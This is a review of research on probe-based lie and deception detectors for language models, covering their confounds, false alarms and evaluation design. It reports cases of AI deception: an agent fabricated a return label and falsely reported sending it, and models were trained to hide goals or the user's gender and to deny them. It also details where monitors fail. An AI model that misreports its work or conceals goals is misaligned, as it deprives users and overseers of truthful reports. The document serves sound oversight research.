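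Most recent studies avoid judging intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly set it aside. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's report with the record of what it did, and doesn't count an honestly reported failure as deception. In one test, agents had to forward a return label but couldn't read the file. One wrote its own "return label", emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Another told the user about the problem and got a lower task-completion score.

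The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) may detect an instruction rather than an intention, although the paper describes them as detecting intent rather than content. This is because they were trained on simple statements placed after contrasting instructions, such as an instruction to pretend to be an honest person.

### When a detector responds to the wrong contrast

A probe learns whatever best separates its two training classes, which may not be the property its designers intended. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice science questions. They first took the average difference in hidden states between a question with its correct answer and the same question with no answer. In Gemma 2 2B, this direction picked the correct option 27.6% of the time, barely above the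 25% expected from guessing. When they subtracted the hidden states for wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 66.5%. The first direction mostly encoded the presence of an answer. Similarly, a lie detector trained on clean true statements and garbled false ones could succeed by detecting clean text.

Formatting can also mislead lie detectors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts that asked a question such as "What is 7+6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the instruction, as in "(13)", while the wrong one followed it, as in "[11]". In Llama 3.3 70B, eight of nine earlier probes had an AUC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually scored the correct answer as less truthful than the wrong one. The ninth had an AUC of 0.96 on this test but 0 on another, so it is no more trustworthy.

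"(13)" breaks a rule set by the prompt, so it isn't ill-formed in the sense used so far. But the result shows that a fault in form can affect a lie detector's score more than truth does. Low probability can cause the same mistake. When von Klinski and colleagues used examples in the prompt to make wrong answers more probable than right ones, the earlier probes' AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 1.00. Malformed text is usually improbable too, so a probe that treats improbable answers as lies would probably flag it.

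Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and pass a fluent but false statement. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that one kind of false answer produces hidden states that largely overlap with those of correct answers, so standard detectors miss it. The overlap makes sense if the model recalls these false answers the same way it recalls facts. A detector of statements the model knows are false should pass such an answer, because the model doesn't represent it as false, but a user who wants to catch factual errors would count it as a miss.

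A probe trained on labelled true and false statements can end up detecting what the model judges false instead of what is false. According to *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026), difference-of-means directions fitted to correct and incorrect answers can follow the model's own judgement when that judgement is wrong.

### Early critiques and the Goldowsky-Dill probe

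Researchers have questioned probe-based lie detectors almost since the first ones were built. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early methods and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways, for instance to negated statements. They also argued that a probe can learn to detect any property that coincides with truth in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues present their tests as concrete evidence for some of these concerns.

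More recently, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack test examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. For example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, the model would not be lying in the sense of knowingly saying something false.

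The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They placed the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest, then trained a logistic regression on the hidden states of individual tokens to distinguish the two conditions. They scored each new response by averaging the scores of its tokens. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary responses.

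In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that figure only by repeating an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary responses, instead of each response's average score. When they corrected the threshold, the detection rate on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is for ordinary responses from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would flag garbled but honest text. The threshold may also depend on few examples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used 1,000 Alpaca responses when reproducing the probe, so about ten lie above the threshold.

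### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested several detectors on lies that a prompt had requested and lies that models had learned through further training. For the trained lies, they made 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One version learned that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

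The table gives each detector's median results on the two kinds of lie. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Output probabilities for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

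On the trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.75, so its scores still contained some information about lying, but it performed close to chance at the threshold set on Alpaca responses. Training wasn't the only cause, because the probe also did poorly when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender. It seems not to detect this style of lie.

A language model that read the tested model's written reasoning did better on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning.

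### Larger probes on current models

Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute much of the earlier weakness to small, narrow training sets. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a falsehood that contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. They trained four types of probe. The largest is a small transformer that reads hidden states from many tokens and six layers.

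They then tested the probes on agents, some of which were instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probes' best AUCs in the two test environments were 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that read the agents' actions.

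The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. For the agent Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a language-model monitor did. Both flagged 1% of the other steps. But this threshold was set using labelled test data, and a deployed detector wouldn't have labelled examples from its future use.

A false alarm rate of 1% per step can also add up over a long task. If alarms were independent, a 50-step task done honestly would have about a 40% chance of at least one. Alarms in the same task are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. In the environment with longer tasks, the probes raised false alarms until Hollinsworth and colleagues made the added question more specific. They warn that false alarms may be a challenge in realistic use.

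The probes also worked in some cases where the text can't reveal a lie. A model with a hidden goal can deny it in the same words as a model that has none. In one such comparison, the probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUC of 0.995.

Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no such goal. For business customers, the probe detected 94% of these false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. For free users, the AUC was 0.75, but the probe detected only 2% of the denials at the same false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, whether the denial to free users is knowingly false depends on which persona's belief is used to judge it.

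### How much hidden states add to other evidence

A detector that needs hidden states should outperform simpler ones that don't. For factual correctness, the improvement is often small:

- In small models, a probe for correct answers was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that used features of the prompt, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). On questions about obscure subjects, it was 2.5 points less accurate.
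- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector based on the model's output. The AUC rose by 0.002 to 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, and by 0.029 to 0.060 on multiple-choice questions.
- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own hidden states did no better than probes on another model's.

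The first of these studies gives a plausible reason. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its hidden states must carry that information. The model may have no representation of whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

Armstrong and colleagues report larger gains. Their direction for correct answers had an AUC of 0.693 on science questions in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. But answer probability is a weak comparison because it also depends on wording. The direction did not help when models wrote their own answers to trivia questions. Using it to choose among five answers gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%.

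Armstrong and colleagues also found that directions for correct answers on different benchmarks were mostly close to perpendicular, with no cosine similarity above 0.31. This fits the finding in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) that error detectors generalise only between tasks that require similar skills. An error detector that works on science questions may therefore need retraining for another task.

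Even for detecting lies, asking the model whether it has been truthful can work about as well as a probe. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest probe had a median AUC of 0.908. The models' probabilities for "Yes" and "No" when asked that question reached 0.913.

### False alarms in a hypothetical set of outputs

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are lies, 500 are malformed but honest, and 9,400 are well-formed and honest. A detector flags 90% of the lies and 1% of the well-formed honest outputs. The table compares the results when it flags 40% of the malformed honest outputs and when it flags only 1% of them.

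| Outputs | Number | Flags, 40% of malformed | Flags, 1% of malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Malformed but honest | 500 | 200 | 5 |
| Well-formed and honest | 9,400 | 94 | 94 |
| Total flags | | 384 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are lies | | 23% | 48% |

At the 40% rate, malformed text makes up 5% of the outputs but accounts for 52% of the flags. Even at the 1% rate, half of the flags are false alarms because lies are rare.

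The problem would be easy to miss in the usual summary figures. At the 40% rate, the detector flags 294 of the 9,900 honest outputs, an overall false-alarm rate of only 3%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC for lies against all honest outputs is about 0.99.

Under the same assumption, raising the threshold to reduce the overall false-alarm rate to 1% would also lower the share of lies caught from 90% to about 72%. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining false alarms would still come from malformed text. A better detector would have to separate malformed text from lies, which changing the threshold cannot do.

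### Designing and testing a detector

The formatting results suggest including malformed and meaningless text in both training and testing, equally often among the lies and the honest outputs, so that a probe can't use form to predict the label. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar by training a new probe partly on questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, so that the true answer disobeyed the prompt. The new probe had an AUC of 1.00 on the formatting test. This is unsurprising, since its training broke the link between truth and obedience, but it also did better on a test less like its training data.

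In that test, the prompt told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther, and the answer that followed was either the character's false one or an ordinary assistant's true one. The new probe's AUC was 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe. But a probe that passes a fixed set of controls can still fail on another test. In Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones, but its AUC on the role-play test was only 0.171.

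Testing should also measure how many lies the detector catches in damaged text, because Haller and colleagues' results suggest that damage could cause missed lies as well as false alarms.

A detector also needs a way to abstain. The three-way probe by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can abstain either because several labels fit the text and the choice between them is uncertain, or because no label fits and the text is unlike anything in the data used to set the rule for assigning labels. Malformed text would plausibly fit no label, but this remains untested.

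Suppose the detector in the hypothetical case abstains on 450 of the 500 malformed outputs (90%) and still flags 40% of the other 50. It would raise 204 flags, 44% of them on lies. The 450 outputs would still need some other check, especially if a real detector also abstained on some lies.

Evaluations should report false alarms separately for each type of honest output, because an overall rate depends on how common each type is in the test set. For a coding agent, these types could include syntax errors, crashes and wrong results. The error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on both misspelled names and false claims in code, so a monitor based on such a feature could flag an honest bug as a lie. Each type also needs enough examples. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 malformed outputs, we can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With only 30 such outputs, we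 could be equally confident only that it is below about 10%.

Some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset of multiple-choice answers in which pressure to avoid harm was supposed to make Llama 3.3 70B lie. Their automated check contradicted 13% of the labels on honest answers and 34% of those on lies. Reading a sample of the flagged outputs would help distinguish labelling errors from real detector failures.

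The last comparison is with a classifier that sees only the wording. As reported earlier, such a classifier was almost perfect on the number comparisons often used to test truth probes. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends a series of increasingly informative baselines when no single one is clearly right. For a lie detector, the series could start with length and wording, then add string probability and the model's own answer to a question about its honesty. The results above suggest that the model's own answer will often be hard to outperform.

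Leaving some types of lie out of training is also useful. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes this as a test of whether a probe has learned about lying in general or only about the lies in its training data.

### When one broad alarm is enough

These distinctions matter less if a person reviews every flag. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, that they are useful even if they detect something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. In the hypothetical case, a reviewer would read 384 outputs instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 lies. At two minutes per output, the review would take about 13 hours instead of 333. Many of the false alarms would be malformed outputs that someone may want to fix anyway.

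This is a good argument for a broad alarm when reviewers can check each output against other evidence. For example, a reviewer with the record of an agent's actions can see that it never sent the file it claims to have sent. But reviewers can't tell from the text alone whether a model is lying about a hidden goal, because an honest model could give the same denial. The volume of flags is another limit. At the same rates, a million outputs a day would produce 38,400 flags, which would take about 1,280 hours to read.

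A detector that flags many kinds of problem is also a poor basis for claims about what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues use the term "strong hope" for being able to make such claims reliably, for example being at least 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods.
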